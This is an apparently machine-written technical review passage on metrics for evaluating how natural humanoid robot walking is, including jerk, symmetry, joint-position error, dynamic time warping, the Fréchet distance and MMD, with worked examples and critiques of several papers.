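*ROOT* compared its policy with Unitree's own controller, which plans movements using a model of the robot, and with a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward. Each controller completed seven or eight trials. The *ROOT* policy had lower joint jerk and higher contact smoothness than Unitree's controller. It also had the most regular strides and the most consistent timing of the three, but Unitree's controller had an average phase offset closer to zero.

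The *ROOT* policy also took fewer strides per second than either alternative, so part of its advantage in jerk may come simply from slower stepping. Making the same joint movements 10% more slowly reduces raw jerk by 27%. A dimensionless measure would have removed this effect.

Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that contact smoothness depends on the scale of the force signal and on the sampling rate, which must be the same for every controller. A mean slope of 1 gives a score of 0.50, but measuring the same force in a unit ten times smaller raises the slope to 10 and lowers the score to 0.09. Cadence entropy likewise requires the same bins for every controller.

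### How much jerk is natural?

*From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* interprets a lower jerk value as "smoother and more natural motion". This is reasonable when the difference comes from jitter, but the most natural walk is not the one with the least jerk. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that a task can require abrupt changes in speed. Walking requires them at every step, when the heel stops quickly on landing and the ankle then pushes off in a short burst.

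A rough calculation shows how much the landing can matter. In the good walk, each foot swings forward 1 m in 0.4 s. Even along the smoothest possible path, its root-mean-square jerk over the whole 1 s cycle is about 265 m/s³. If the heel comes down at 0.3 m/s and stops within 0.02 s, the jerk during the stop is about 3,000 m/s³, which raises the cycle's root-mean-square jerk to about 500 m/s³. A glide in which the foot settles without an impact would stay near 265 m/s³, so it would score as much smoother than the good walk on raw jerk. Izadpanah and colleagues similarly caution that high jerk may reflect more dynamic movement as well as abrupt artifacts.

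A better target is the amount of jerk in recorded movement. *HIPC* (2026) adds up how far a motion's jerk in each frame is from the average in a set of recordings, so it penalizes too little jerk as well as too much. However, jerk in a real stride is low while the leg swings and high when the foot lands, so even a recorded stride would not get a perfect score.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DisCoRD*, avoid this problem by comparing each frame with the same frame of a matching recording. Their symmetric jerk error is

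sJPE = (1/n) Σ |J_pred − J_true| / (|J_pred| + |J_true|)

where J_true is the jerk in the recording, J_pred is the jerk in the generated motion and n is the number of frames. Twice the recorded jerk and half the recorded jerk both score 0.33. A frozen body scores 1 whenever the recorded jerk is not zero. The error splits into a part for excess jerk, which indicates noise, and a part for missing jerk, which indicates movement that is too static. When the team added random noise to recorded motion, the first part rose sharply and the second stayed low.

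The researchers also tested symmetric jerk error against human judgment by asking participants to rank the output of three motion models from most to least natural. For each sample, they correlated these rankings with jerk error and with joint position error, the average distance between generated and recorded joints. The average correlation was 0.483 for jerk error and 0.181 for position error.

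This supports jerk error as the better of the two, but the evidence is limited. The researchers removed the 10% of samples on which the human scores differed least between models, which probably made the correlations higher than they would be for all samples. Each correlation also covers only three models, one of which was the team's own. In a separate reconstruction test, that model had the lowest jerk error of the three (0.385, compared with 0.404 and 0.512) but the highest position error. If raters liked that model's output, that alone would favour jerk error.

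### Jerk on the other test gaits

A limp can change only the delay between the legs, so that each leg still moves as it does in the good walk. Every leg joint then has the same jerk and SPARC score, though the trunk may move less smoothly. *Movement smoothness in chronic post-stroke individuals walking in an outdoor environment* (Garcia, da Cunha and colleagues, 2021) used a waist sensor to compare 32 people who had had a stroke with 32 healthy people. After adjustment for walking speed, the stroke group was less smooth in side-to-side tilting and, among those with milder impairment, in turning. The groups did not differ significantly in forward and backward tilting. Smoothness did not correlate with the symmetry index for step length, so neither measure can replace the other.

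Normalization can hide the difference between the shuffle and the good walk. The shuffle's strides are 0.4 times as long and take 0.4 times as much time, so the raw jerk of the swinging foot is 6.25 times as high. But if the foot speeds up and slows down in the same pattern, the two gaits have the same log dimensionless jerk, because normalization removes the effects of duration and amplitude. Short steps alone therefore cannot explain the less smooth gait of Beck and colleagues' patients, whose disease often causes shuffling.

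The hop has high jerk because the legs have to stop the body's fall and launch it again within 0.3 s. If the ground force rises and falls as half a sine wave, the vertical jerk of the centre of mass is about 147 m/s³, compared with about 28 m/s³ for a walk in which the centre of mass rises and falls 4 cm twice a second. A skilled hopper would also have high jerk, so the value does not show that the gait is faulty.

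At 1.0 m/s the loop has the same jerk as the human stride it repeats, and its cadence entropy is zero. At 1.5 m/s its raw jerk is 3.4 times as high. A person who kept the same pattern of movement and reached that speed by increasing stride length and stride frequency equally would have only 2.25 times as much. The loop's log dimensionless jerk would not change, so the difference would show only in raw jerk, and only by comparison with a recording of a person walking at the same speed.

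## Comparison with a matched human recording

Jerk, symmetry and contact timing each describe one property of a gait. With a recording of a person walking at the same speed, researchers can compare the whole movement, joint by joint and frame by frame. They usually use position errors, angle errors, correlations or dynamic time warping, which can give conflicting results for the same two movements.

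### Position and angle errors

The mean joint-position error is the average distance between each joint and the same joint in the recording:

E = (1 / NT) Σ ‖p_j(t) − p̂_j(t)‖

The sum runs over N joints and T frames. The position of joint j in frame t is p_j(t) in the tested motion and p̂_j(t) in the reference motion. The global version uses positions in the room. The root-relative version first subtracts the pelvis position, so a robot that copies every pose but drifts off course has a global error and no root-relative error. In *MimicAll* (2026), a benchmark with 464 humanoid bodies, the root-relative error does not correct for direction, so a robot that turns too far still scores badly.

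The two versions can differ widely. When Araújo and colleagues trained policies on Unitree's own retargeted motions, the median error was 73 mm globally but only 23 mm relative to the root. In both papers, measurement also stops when a policy fails, so the error means little without the success rate, because a robot that falls early can have a low error.

The mean joint-angle error is the average absolute difference between the two sets of joint angles, |q_j(t) − q̂_j(t)|. It does not depend on limb length, but it gives a one-degree error at the wrist the same weight as one at the hip, which moves the whole leg. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.055 rad, or about 3°, for a Unitree G1 policy trained on human walking. The corresponding median for the policies with the 23 mm error is 0.467 rad, which would be 27° per joint if it were an average. An error that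 large is hard to reconcile with such a small position error, so the figure probably combines all the joints instead of averaging them. If 29 joints are each off by 0.087 rad, the square root of their summed squared errors is 0.47 rad.

### Correlation over the gait cycle

Correlation compares the shapes of two curves. Researchers rescale both gait cycles to run from 0% to 100% and compute

r = Σ(x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_k − x̄)² · Σ(y_k − ȳ)²)

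where x_k and y_k are the two joint angles at point k of the cycle, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if one curve is an enlarged, shrunken or vertically shifted copy of the other. Correlation therefore ignores amplitude and offset.

*Assessment of Waveform Similarity in Clinical Gait Data* (Iosa, Cereatti and colleagues, 2014) shows that correlation can miss a large difference between two gait curves. Iosa and colleagues took the average knee curve of 15 healthy people, shrank it to 30% of its range and added 15° to simulate a stiff knee that never straightens. The altered curve still correlated perfectly with the original. The root-mean-square error was 12°, but it was also 10° for a knee that had a normal range and was 10° too straight, so it did not distinguish the two faults clearly. They therefore fit a line, y = a₁x + a₀, where x is the original curve and y is the altered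 one, and report a₁ for amplitude, a₀ for offset and R² (the square of the correlation) for shape. For the stiff knee, a₁ is 0.3, a₀ is 15° and R² is 1.

Real patients can also score highly. In the same study, the average R² for 34 stroke patients was 0.90 at the hip, 0.75 at the knee and 0.40 at the ankle, compared with 0.99, 0.97 and 0.89 for the healthy group. An R² of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, so a knee correlation above 0.8 is weak evidence that a robot walks like a healthy person.

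Correlation depends on timing. Delaying a sine-shaped curve by a tenth of its cycle lowers its correlation with the original to 0.81. Di Marco, Scalona and colleagues (2018), in *How to choose and interpret similarity indices to quantify the variability*, simulated changes in range, offset and timing and found that root-mean-square deviation responded to all three. When they varied the curves about as much as ten healthy men differed from one another, the typical deviation from the group's average was 3° at the hip, 5° at the knee and 2° at the ankle. A robot with errors this small is about as close to the average walker as another healthy person is.

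### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches the time axis of two movements so that similar poses line up, then adds up the remaining differences. Let c(i, j) be the difference between frame i of one movement and frame j of the other. The lowest total cost of aligning the movements up to those frames is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

and the DTW distance is the value for the last frame of each. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists the rules for a valid alignment. It must start with the two first frames and end with the two last, and it can neither go back in time nor skip a frame.

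Suppose a robot bends its knee slightly too early and not quite far enough:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0° | 0° | 20° | 60° | 20° | 0° |
| Robot | 0° | 20° | 55° | 20° | 0° | 0° |

Frame by frame, the differences add up to 115°, an average of 19° per frame. DTW pairs the robot's first frame with the person's first two, and its next three frames with the person's third, fourth and fifth. It also pairs the robot's last two frames with the person's last. Only the peaks, 55° and 60°, still differ, so the DTW distance is 5°.

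This is useful if a small delay doesn't matter, but the distance ignores timing altogether. If a robot froze in mid-step for a full second, DTW could pair all the extra frames with one frame of the recording, adding almost nothing to the distance. *The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) notes that two different movements can have a distance of zero. *Adaptive multichannel FES neuroprosthesis with learning control and automatic gait assessment* applies DTW to the joint angles of people walking with electrical muscle stimulation, and warns that unrestricted warping can give "extreme and unnatural results".

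One remedy is to limit the difference between i and j. At 50 frames a second, a limit of five frames allows a shift of up to 0.1 s. Another is to report how much warping the alignment needed, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their average was 69 ms, so the 0.055 rad error does not depend on large shifts. They also warped all the joints together. If each leg had its own alignment, DTW could entirely remove the uneven timing between the legs that occurs in a limp.

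Because DTW adds up differences along the alignment, longer clips tend to have larger distances. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the clips, joints and weights are the same.

### Matching the speed

Walking speed alone changes most gait measurements. *Effects of walking speed on gait biomechanics in healthy participants* (Fukuchi, Fukuchi and Duarte, 2019) combined 20 studies and found that young adults who slowed down took shorter, less frequent steps, bent their knees less and produced smaller joint torques.

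Gil-Agudo, Pérez-Nombela and colleagues (2011), in *Gait kinematic analysis in patients*, show how much a difference in walking speed can distort a comparison. Their 12 patients with a partial spinal cord injury walked at 0.72 m/s, and 20 healthy people walked at 1.28 m/s. The groups differed significantly in every measure of step length and timing. When the healthy group slowed to 0.71 m/s, all of those differences disappeared. The patients' knees still moved through a smaller range, 48° compared with 57°, so speed alone did not explain this difference.

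A gait can be normal at one speed and faulty at another. Zhang and colleagues' policy takes flat, shuffling steps at low speeds, and their human recordings also include slow shuffling. Compared with an ordinary walk, those steps would have looked like a fault.

For bodies of different size, the Froude number gives a closer match than speed in metres per second.

### Matching the body

Measuring position error also requires a reference motion that fits the robot, and retargeting can introduce faults. Araújo and colleagues traced most of the faults they found to the way other retargeting methods scale the human body. Suppose a method scales a person's legs to 70% but the path of the pelvis to 80%. A 70 cm step then becomes 49 cm for the legs and 56 cm for the pelvis, and the foot has to slide 7 cm to make up the difference.

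In the worst case, a retargeted dance put part of the robot 60 cm below the floor. The policy trained on it failed in all 100 trials in the ordinary simulation, but policies trained on other retargeted versions of the same dance succeeded in at least 99. A high error may come from the reference rather than the policy. Errors are also hard to compare across retargeting methods because each policy follows a different reference, and one that has lost some of the original movement may be easier to follow. The researchers therefore also asked 20 people which retargeted clips looked more like the original human motion.

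Because the reference may include movements the robot can't make, Zhang and colleagues also tested a teacher policy that sees the whole reference pose while it moves. Its angle error was 0.033 rad, compared with 0.055 rad for the final policy. The teacher's error suggests how closely a physically simulated robot can follow these references, which makes the final policy's error easier to interpret.

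### The Gait Divergence Analysis Framework

The divergence score that Feng and colleagues computed for their treadmill walkers and Unitree G1 combines several of these comparisons. They call the method the Gait Divergence Analysis Framework. They used 28 matched speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 m/s, ran the robot with Unitree's own controller, and averaged the strides at each speed. The score has four components:

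- **Waveform similarity** is R = 0.5 r_angle + 0.3 r_torque + 0.2 r_power, where each r is the correlation between the human and robot curves, averaged over the joints.
- **Asymmetry** is SI = (|Δmax| + |Δmin|) / (M_max + M_min), averaged over six pairs of joints. Δmax and Δmin are the left-right differences in a joint's largest and smallest angles, and M_max and M_min are the average sizes of those angles in people.
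- **Work asymmetry**, A, compares the mechanical work of the left and right joints in the same way, with positive and negative work counted separately.
- **Work divergence** is d = ½(|W⁺_H − W⁺_R| / |W⁺_H| + |W⁻_H − W⁻_R| / |W⁻_H|), averaged over the joints. W⁺ and W⁻ are positive and negative work per cycle, for human (H) and robot (R).

The composite cost gives equal weight to symmetry and human-likeness and divides both work terms by ten. Written out, it is

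C = 0.25(SI + 1 − R) + 0.025(A + d)

and lower values are better.

| Speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform similarity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Asymmetry, robot | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.751 | 0.677 |
| Asymmetry, people | 0.807 | 0.726 | 0.625 | 0.555 | 0.494 |
| Work asymmetry, robot | 3.37 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Work asymmetry, people | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
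| Work divergence | 3.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Composite cost | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

An engineer could use the results for individual joints to improve the gait, for example by responding to the robot's overworked knees and weak ankle push-off with a springier ankle or a reward for push-off. The waveform similarity in the table is much lower than the correlations for hip and knee angles, which were mostly above 0.8, because it also includes torque, power and the joints of the foot.

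The composite is harder to defend. Feng and colleagues set the weights by hand. They gave joint angles the most weight because angles are the most repeatable measurements, and they scaled down the work asymmetry so that symmetry of movement would dominate. But the cost falls by 0.22 between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, and the two work terms still account for 0.14 of that. Without them, the cost would fall only from 0.35 to 0.27. Almost half of the 0.22 fall occurs between 0.5 and 0.75 m/s, where waveform similarity and asymmetry both get slightly worse. The work terms are ratios to human work, and people do little work at some joints when they walk slowly, so small denominators probably explain part of the high cost at 0.5 m/s.

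At 0.5 m/s, the asymmetry index barely separates the robot (0.829) from people (0.807). The human value would also be a very large asymmetry for healthy walkers, whose left and right sides usually differ by a few per cent. The human values for hip flexion and the knee were close to zero, so the other four pairs of joints must average about 1.2.

Sign conventions could produce such values. If a leg's sideways angle is positive when the leg tilts left, one hip may range from −5° to 10° and the other, moving as its mirror image, from −10° to 5°. The formula then gives 0.67 for a perfectly symmetric gait. The paper doesn't establish whether this happened, but an index this high for healthy people needs an explanation.

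The composite also uses the robot's asymmetry without subtracting the human value. If the average human gait is compared with itself, R is 1 and d is 0, but the composite is still 0.21 at 0.5 m/s and 0.13 at 1.5 m/s. This drop of 0.08 is more than a third of the robot's improvement over the same speeds. The robot's asymmetry index also fell over this range, but the gap between it and the human value grew from 0.02 to 0.18.

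Measurement error may explain some of the poor result at low speed. The researchers timed the robot's gait cycles by a peak in the ankle angle, which shrank or vanished when the robot walked slowly. Misplacing the start of a cycle shifts every curve and lowers the correlations.

The composite has not been validated against human ratings, so we don't know whether observers would prefer a gait that scores 0.29 to one that scores 0.51. *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (Dietzel and Martin, 2024) compared similarity measures with human ratings for a robot arm that imitated dancers. Twelve people rated 15 pairs of human and robot movements, and Gromov DTW, a variant that can compare bodies with different joints, looked most promising. The study is small and does not involve walking, but the same procedure would work for gaits.

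### Scoring a policy on its own training clip

*Predictive Style Matching* compared three policies for the G1. The first learned from a task reward alone. The second, called Tracking, also received a reward for matching the pose in a recorded clip at each moment.

The third used the paper's own method. A neural network first learned from human recordings how to use the last half-second of leg movement and the commanded velocity to predict 17 upper-body joint angles, step length, step width and other gait quantities. During training, the policy then earned a reward for matching these predictions. Because the predictions depend on leg movement, they change when the robot stumbles, whereas a recorded clip continues unchanged.

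The researchers scored each policy by giving it the velocities of a recorded walk as commands and computing the DTW distance between the robot's movement and that recording. The upper-body distance was 2.41 for the task-only policy and 0.31 for the new method. For gait quantities, the distances were 0.81 and 0.21. Tracking had the lowest distances.

Tracking's low distance shows that its training worked, but does not make it the most natural policy. It had trained on the same clips used for scoring, so the paper treats its result as a lower bound. Scoring Tracking this way is circular because it rewards the policy for something that training has already optimized. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error called double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. When the researchers pushed the robots, Tracking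 fell in 21.5% of trials, compared with 4.1% for the task-only policy and 4.4% for the new method. A person who is pushed moves their arms and legs out of the normal pattern to stay upright, and those movements increase the measured distance from the clip.

The new method's result is also partly circular. The scoring clips were held out, but the method's reward and the upper-body distance use the same joint angles with the same weights, and the task-only policy had no reward for its arms. The eightfold reduction is good evidence that the method teaches the robot to move its upper body as in the recordings, but weaker evidence that the whole gait looks more natural.

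Holding out clips at random may not be enough, because the training data can still contain another actor's performance of the same motion. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) therefore keeps all recordings of a motion together in either the training set or the test set, including mirrored copies and performances by different actors. This leaves 353 test motions that do not appear in the training data. *SONIC* (2025) tests separately on new performances of familiar motions, unfamiliar kinds of motion, and an outside collection. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) distinguishes between recordings that come from its training sources and movements estimated from video.

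These splits prevent a policy from scoring well merely by memorizing clips, but it can still do well only on the measure it was trained to improve. A policy trained to reduce joint error may have a low error on new motions and still slide its feet, so an independent test also needs to measure something that the reward did not include.

### The loop and the other test gaits

The loop is the extreme case of circular evaluation. Its position error, angle error and DTW distance are all zero, and its correlation is 1, when it is compared at 1.0 m/s with the stride it repeats. No real walker could match this, since even the person who made the recording would take a slightly different next stride. Averaging strides before the comparison, as the Gait Divergence Analysis Framework does, also hides the loop's lack of variation.

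At 1.5 m/s the loop should do worse against a person walking at that speed. Suppose both hips follow a sine wave, but the person's swings 24° either side of its middle position and the loop's still swings 20°. The correlation is still 1. The average angle error over the normalized cycle is 2.5°, and unrestricted DTW lowers it to about 1° because only the tops and bottoms of the larger swing have no match. The root-mean-square error is 2.8°, about the 3° by which healthy people typically deviate from their average at the hip, and no fault would be apparent from any of these values.

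Rescaling the cycle also discards its duration. The loop takes 0.67 s per stride at this speed, but a person who lengthened and quickened each stride equally would take 0.82 s. Comparing the recordings without rescaling or warping them would show this difference.

The limping gait can also pass this comparison. If both legs' curves start at the right heel's contact, the left leg's curve is a tenth of a cycle out of place, and the correlation for a sine-shaped hip curve is 0.81. The correlation rises to 1 if each leg's curve starts at that leg's own heel contact. The hop is easy to detect when both curves start at the same contact, because one leg is half a cycle out of place and its correlation is −1.

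Correlation is the wrong measure for the shuffle. If the hips follow the recorded curve with 40% of the swing, the correlation is perfect even though the average angle error is 7.6°. Every measure based on joint angles can miss the glide. Its joints could exactly copy a recorded 1.1 m/s walk while the supporting foot slips backwards at 0.1 m/s. Only the global position error would reveal the slip, because it would grow by 10 cm every second.

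## Distance between distributions of motion

There are many natural ways to walk, so a policy can walk naturally and still differ from the recording it is compared with. Judging a policy by its distance from one recording can even favour poor movement. Hernandez Ruiz, Gall and Moreno-Noguer (2018), in *Human Motion Prediction via Spatio-Temporal Inpainting*, point out that networks trained to minimize this distance tend towards a static average pose, which is never far from any of the possible movements. Researchers therefore also compare a set of generated motions with a set of recordings, to see whether both contain the same kinds of movement in similar proportions.

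### The Fréchet distance

The most common of these measures comes from image generation. Its name there is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, after the Inception network that supplies the image features. Many motion papers keep the name, although their features come from elsewhere. The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut both sets of motion into clips.
2. Convert each clip into a list of numbers, its features. These may be joint angles or the outputs of a neural network trained on motion.
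3. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
4. Put the results into the formula

d² = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the generated (g) or recorded (r) motion, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Papers usually report d² and call it the distance. Lower is better, and the value is 0 only when the means and covariances match exactly.

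With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_g − μ_r)² + (σ_g − σ_r)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose people's strides average 0.7 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and a policy's strides average 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

With several features, the formula also depends on how they are correlated. People who walk faster take longer and quicker strides. Suppose stride length and stride frequency each have a variance of 1 after rescaling, and their correlation is 0.9 in people but 0 in the policy. Each feature alone gives a distance of 0, but the two together give 0.61.

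### Different movements with a distance of zero

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it cannot distinguish two sets that agree in both. Suppose half the human strides are 0.5 m long and half are 0.9 m. Their mean is 0.7 m and their standard deviation is 0.2 m. A policy that draws its strides from a normal distribution with those values scores a perfect 0. Yet 76% of its strides differ by more than 5 cm from both human lengths, and 38% are between 0.6 and 0.8 m, where there are no human strides.

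Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that every distribution with some variation has such a counterpart. As an example, Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set.

*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) shows that image features do not follow a normal distribution, and proposes fitting a mixture of normal distributions instead. Such a mixture could represent the two stride groups separately. Gait recordings probably do not follow a normal distribution either, since standing, walking and running form distinct groups.

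### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares clips in pairs instead of summarizing each set by its mean and covariance. It needs a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two clips are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The clips x and x′ come from people, y and y′ come from the policy, and E is the average over random pairs. The result is positive when clips resemble others from their own set more than they resemble clips from the other set.

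A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2s²), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the difference grows beyond the width s. In the stride example, a width of 0.1 m gives 0.50 + 0.33 − 0.60 = 0.23, so MMD detects the difference that the Fréchet distance misses. With a width of 1 m, all the strides count as almost equally similar, and the result is about 0.000002. MMD can therefore miss a difference if the researcher chooses the wrong width.

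*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced a version called the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Its kernel is a cubic polynomial, so it compares skewness as well as means and variances. *Back to Basics* (2025), a study of motion generation, describes it as more reliable than the Fréchet distance. The KID would not help with the strides, however, because both distributions are symmetric, so their skewness is equal and the KID is also 0.

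Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *T-GMP*, used MMD to evaluate a Kuavo humanoid that adapts its gait to the terrain. They compared 10-frame clips of joint positions with human motion capture. Their policy averaged 0.1301 and had the lowest value on every terrain. Since an MMD depends on its kernel and features, the figure is useful mainly for ranking the policies within the paper. At the training data's 50 frames per second, each clip lasts 0.2 s, less than half a step of the good walk, so the score reflects poses and brief movements more than the timing of steps. The policies had also trained on data derived from the same motion capture.

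### Power spectra

A power spectrum shows how much of a joint's movement occurs at each frequency. It does not change when the movement starts a little later, so comparing spectra does not penalize a policy for being slightly out of step with a recording.

Gopalakrishnan, Mali and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Temporal Model for Human Motion Prediction*, based their normalized power spectrum similarity (NPSS) on this idea. Despite its name, lower values are better. For each joint coordinate, they rescale the recorded and generated spectra so that each sums to 1. They then compute the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one spectrum into the other by moving power between frequencies:

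EMD = Σ_f |C_X(f) − C_Y(f)|

C_X(f) and C_Y(f) are the shares of power at or below frequency f. NPSS averages the distance between the two distributions over all coordinates and sequences, giving more weight to those with more power. A four-second clip has frequencies 0.25 Hz apart, so if a recorded hip swings at 1 Hz, a generated swing at 1.25 Hz has a distance of 1 and a swing at 2 Hz has a distance of 4.

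The formula printed in the paper subtracts the two spectra directly, which would give 2 in both cases. Scores from that formula cannot exceed 2, but the paper reports scores of up to 4.88, so the researchers presumably used the cumulative shares. *HUMOF* (2025) still uses NPSS for predictions longer than a second, but describes it as a Euclidean distance between spectra, which is a third formula.

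Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also asked people which of two generated motions was closer to a recording. NPSS agreed with the majority in 65 of 80 comparisons, and mean squared error in 39. But the test favoured NPSS, because the researchers told participants not to look for point-by-point matches in time, and the ranking by squared error used only the first second of movement. Only 20 of the comparisons showed walking.

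Hernandez Ruiz and colleagues object that comparing one sequence with another is the wrong approach, and propose two measures for whole sets. Power-spectrum entropy is low when a few frequencies hold most of the power and high when power is spread widely. A value below that of the recordings suggests movement that is too close to an average, and a value above it suggests noise. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets' spectra:

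KL(P, Q) = Σ_f P(f) log(P(f)/Q(f))

The KL divergence between two power spectra depends on its direction. Suppose 80% of the power in human movement is at the stride frequency and 20% is at higher frequencies, while a policy has 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.43 from human to policy and 0.18 from policy to human. The first is larger because the policy has little power at the higher frequencies that people use. Similar values in both directions would suggest that the two sets of motion differ but are equally complex.

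Short clips limit all these measures, because a clip of T seconds can only separate frequencies that are at least 1/T Hz apart. *The MI-Motion Dataset and Benchmark for 3D Multi-Person Motion Prediction* (2023) uses one-second clips, whose 1 Hz resolution is too coarse to distinguish 1.0 strides per second from 1.2. Measures that ignore delays can also miss wrong timing between the legs. If each leg in the limp or the hop moves as it does in the good walk, every joint has a normal spectrum despite the wrong timing.

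### The Fréchet Motion Distance

Maiorca, Yoon and Dutoit (2022), in *Evaluating the Quality of a Synthesized Motion with the Fréchet Motion Distance*, tested whether the Fréchet distance responds to damaged motion. They represented each pose by the directions between neighbouring joints and stored each direction's three coordinates as the red, green and blue values of an image, with time along its width. They then trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct these images, using motion from six actors in Human3.6M, a large motion capture collection, and used the compressed versions as features.

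The researchers then added noise to another actor's movement and measured the distance between the noisy and clean versions. They used Gaussian noise across all joints, sudden large errors at some joints, and temporal noise, which disturbed only some of the frames. They repeated each test 100 times with clips of 18, 34 and 64 frames.

The score rose with the amount of noise in every case, but it was much lower for temporal noise. The researchers conclude that their features do not capture temporal breaks well. The test's design may explain part of the difference, since the same setting controlled the strength of the other types of noise but the number of frames affected by temporal noise. Either way, a low score is weak evidence that a motion has no brief glitches.

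The test also did not include a limp, a shuffle or any other fault of a learned gait. Maiorca and colleagues call for further validation on generated motion. Like joint angles, their features could not detect a sliding foot. The measure is still used for robots. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports it, but cautions that it does not directly measure whether a robot can perform the motion.

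### Scoring a humanoid with the Fréchet distance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, applied the Fréchet distance to NAVIAI, a humanoid 1.65 m tall. They first trained a network, the Generative Motion Prior, on retargeted human walking to predict the robot's next pose from its current pose and the commanded velocity. They then kept this network fixed while training the policy, which they rewarded for matching the predicted joint angles and the predicted positions of keypoints such as the wrists and ankles.

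The team computed one Fréchet distance from joint angles and another from keypoint positions. They compared their policy with several others, including two reinforcement learning policies, one with an adversarial motion prior and one without.

| Policy | Distance, joint angles | Distance, keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Standing-and-walking controller | 4.093 | 0.088 |
| Same, with adversarial motion prior | 2.712 | 0.065 |
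| Reward-shaping policy | 3.118 | 0.058 |
| Same, with adversarial motion prior | 2.088 | 0.021 |
| Generative Motion Prior | 0.931 | 0.004 |
| Same, without joint-angle reward | 1.338 | 0.012 |
| Same, without keypoint reward | 1.065 | 0.015 |

The Generative Motion Prior has the lowest value in both columns by a wide margin. But the reference set appears to have been the training set, since the paper describes a single collection of 37 recordings, about 16 minutes long, and no separate recordings for testing. The evaluation is also circular because the rewards and the distances use the same quantities. Removing the joint-angle reward increased the joint-angle distance the most, and removing the keypoint reward did the same for the keypoint distance.

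The policies with an adversarial motion prior also learned from human recordings, so their higher distances suggest that the new method reproduces its training data more closely. It is less certain that the new method would also be closer to people outside those 37 recordings. Scoring other human recordings would show how large a distance is normal between one set of people and another.

The choice of features also changes the ranking. The reward-shaping policy without a motion prior scores worse than the standing-and-walking controller with a motion prior when the distance is computed from joint angles, but better when it is computed from keypoints.

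### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Most papers on generating human motion from text extract features with the same network, published in 2022. *RoleMotion* (2025) reports criticism that this network is weak and outdated, and *Progressive Human Motion Generation Based on Text and Few Motion Frames* (2025) finds that it distinguishes poorly between real motion and the output of recent models. Both papers trained replacements. *TACD* (2026) repeats its comparisons with a second set of networks, and *HIPC* uses one made specifically for the Unitree G1. Each network defines its own scale, so FID scores from different networks are not directly comparable. The survey *Human Motion Generation* adds that the features may not reflect overall quality and that the Fréchet distance has disagreed with human judgments of dance.

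Even with the same network, small differences in score may mean little. In *Rethinking Diffusion for Text-Driven Human Motion Generation* (2024), converting real motion to joint positions and back raised its score from 0.002 to 0.015. A competing model, MoMask, had a published score of 0.045 but scored 0.093 in the paper's reproduction. The paper's own model scored 0.061, which is worse than MoMask's published score but better than its reproduced one.

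The number of clips matters because estimates of the mean and covariance contain random errors, and the formula turns errors in either direction into a positive distance. If two samples of ten strides come from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the distance between them is about 0.012 on average. That is more than half of the 0.02 for the policy whose strides actually differed. Large feature sets increase this error because a covariance matrix for p features has p(p + 1)/2 separate values to estimate, or 131,328 for 512 features. In one of Chen's tests, the distance between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 to 1.99 as each set grew from 2,000 to 25,000 images.

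A fair comparison requires the same number of clips for every model, but this isn't enough. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the score's bias depends on the model, so one model can beat another only because its bias is smaller. They estimate the score at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives an example in which the score reliably ranks two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. The KID's main advantage is that it has an estimator without this bias.

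Clip length determines which faults the features can capture. A single pose shows whether the knees are bent, a clip of one stride can show a limp, and only a longer clip can show whether successive strides differ.

Scores also depend on the retargeting method, since its faults become part of the reference. A difference in body size can also look like unnatural movement. *DreamControl* (2025) found that its method's advantage did not extend to a task of picking up objects, and suggests that this was because the short G1 robot often reached at shoulder level for objects that people pick up at waist level. *MotionPersona* (2025) reduces this problem by dividing joint positions by leg length. It also provides a useful baseline by scoring held-out human recordings on a separate Fréchet distance, based on foot height and speed. These recordings score 0.83 rather than 0.

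A large distance is not necessarily a fault. *Moving Through Clutter* (2026) measures how far movement through a cluttered space departs from ordinary walking on flat ground, and treats a higher value as a sign of adaptation to the obstacles.

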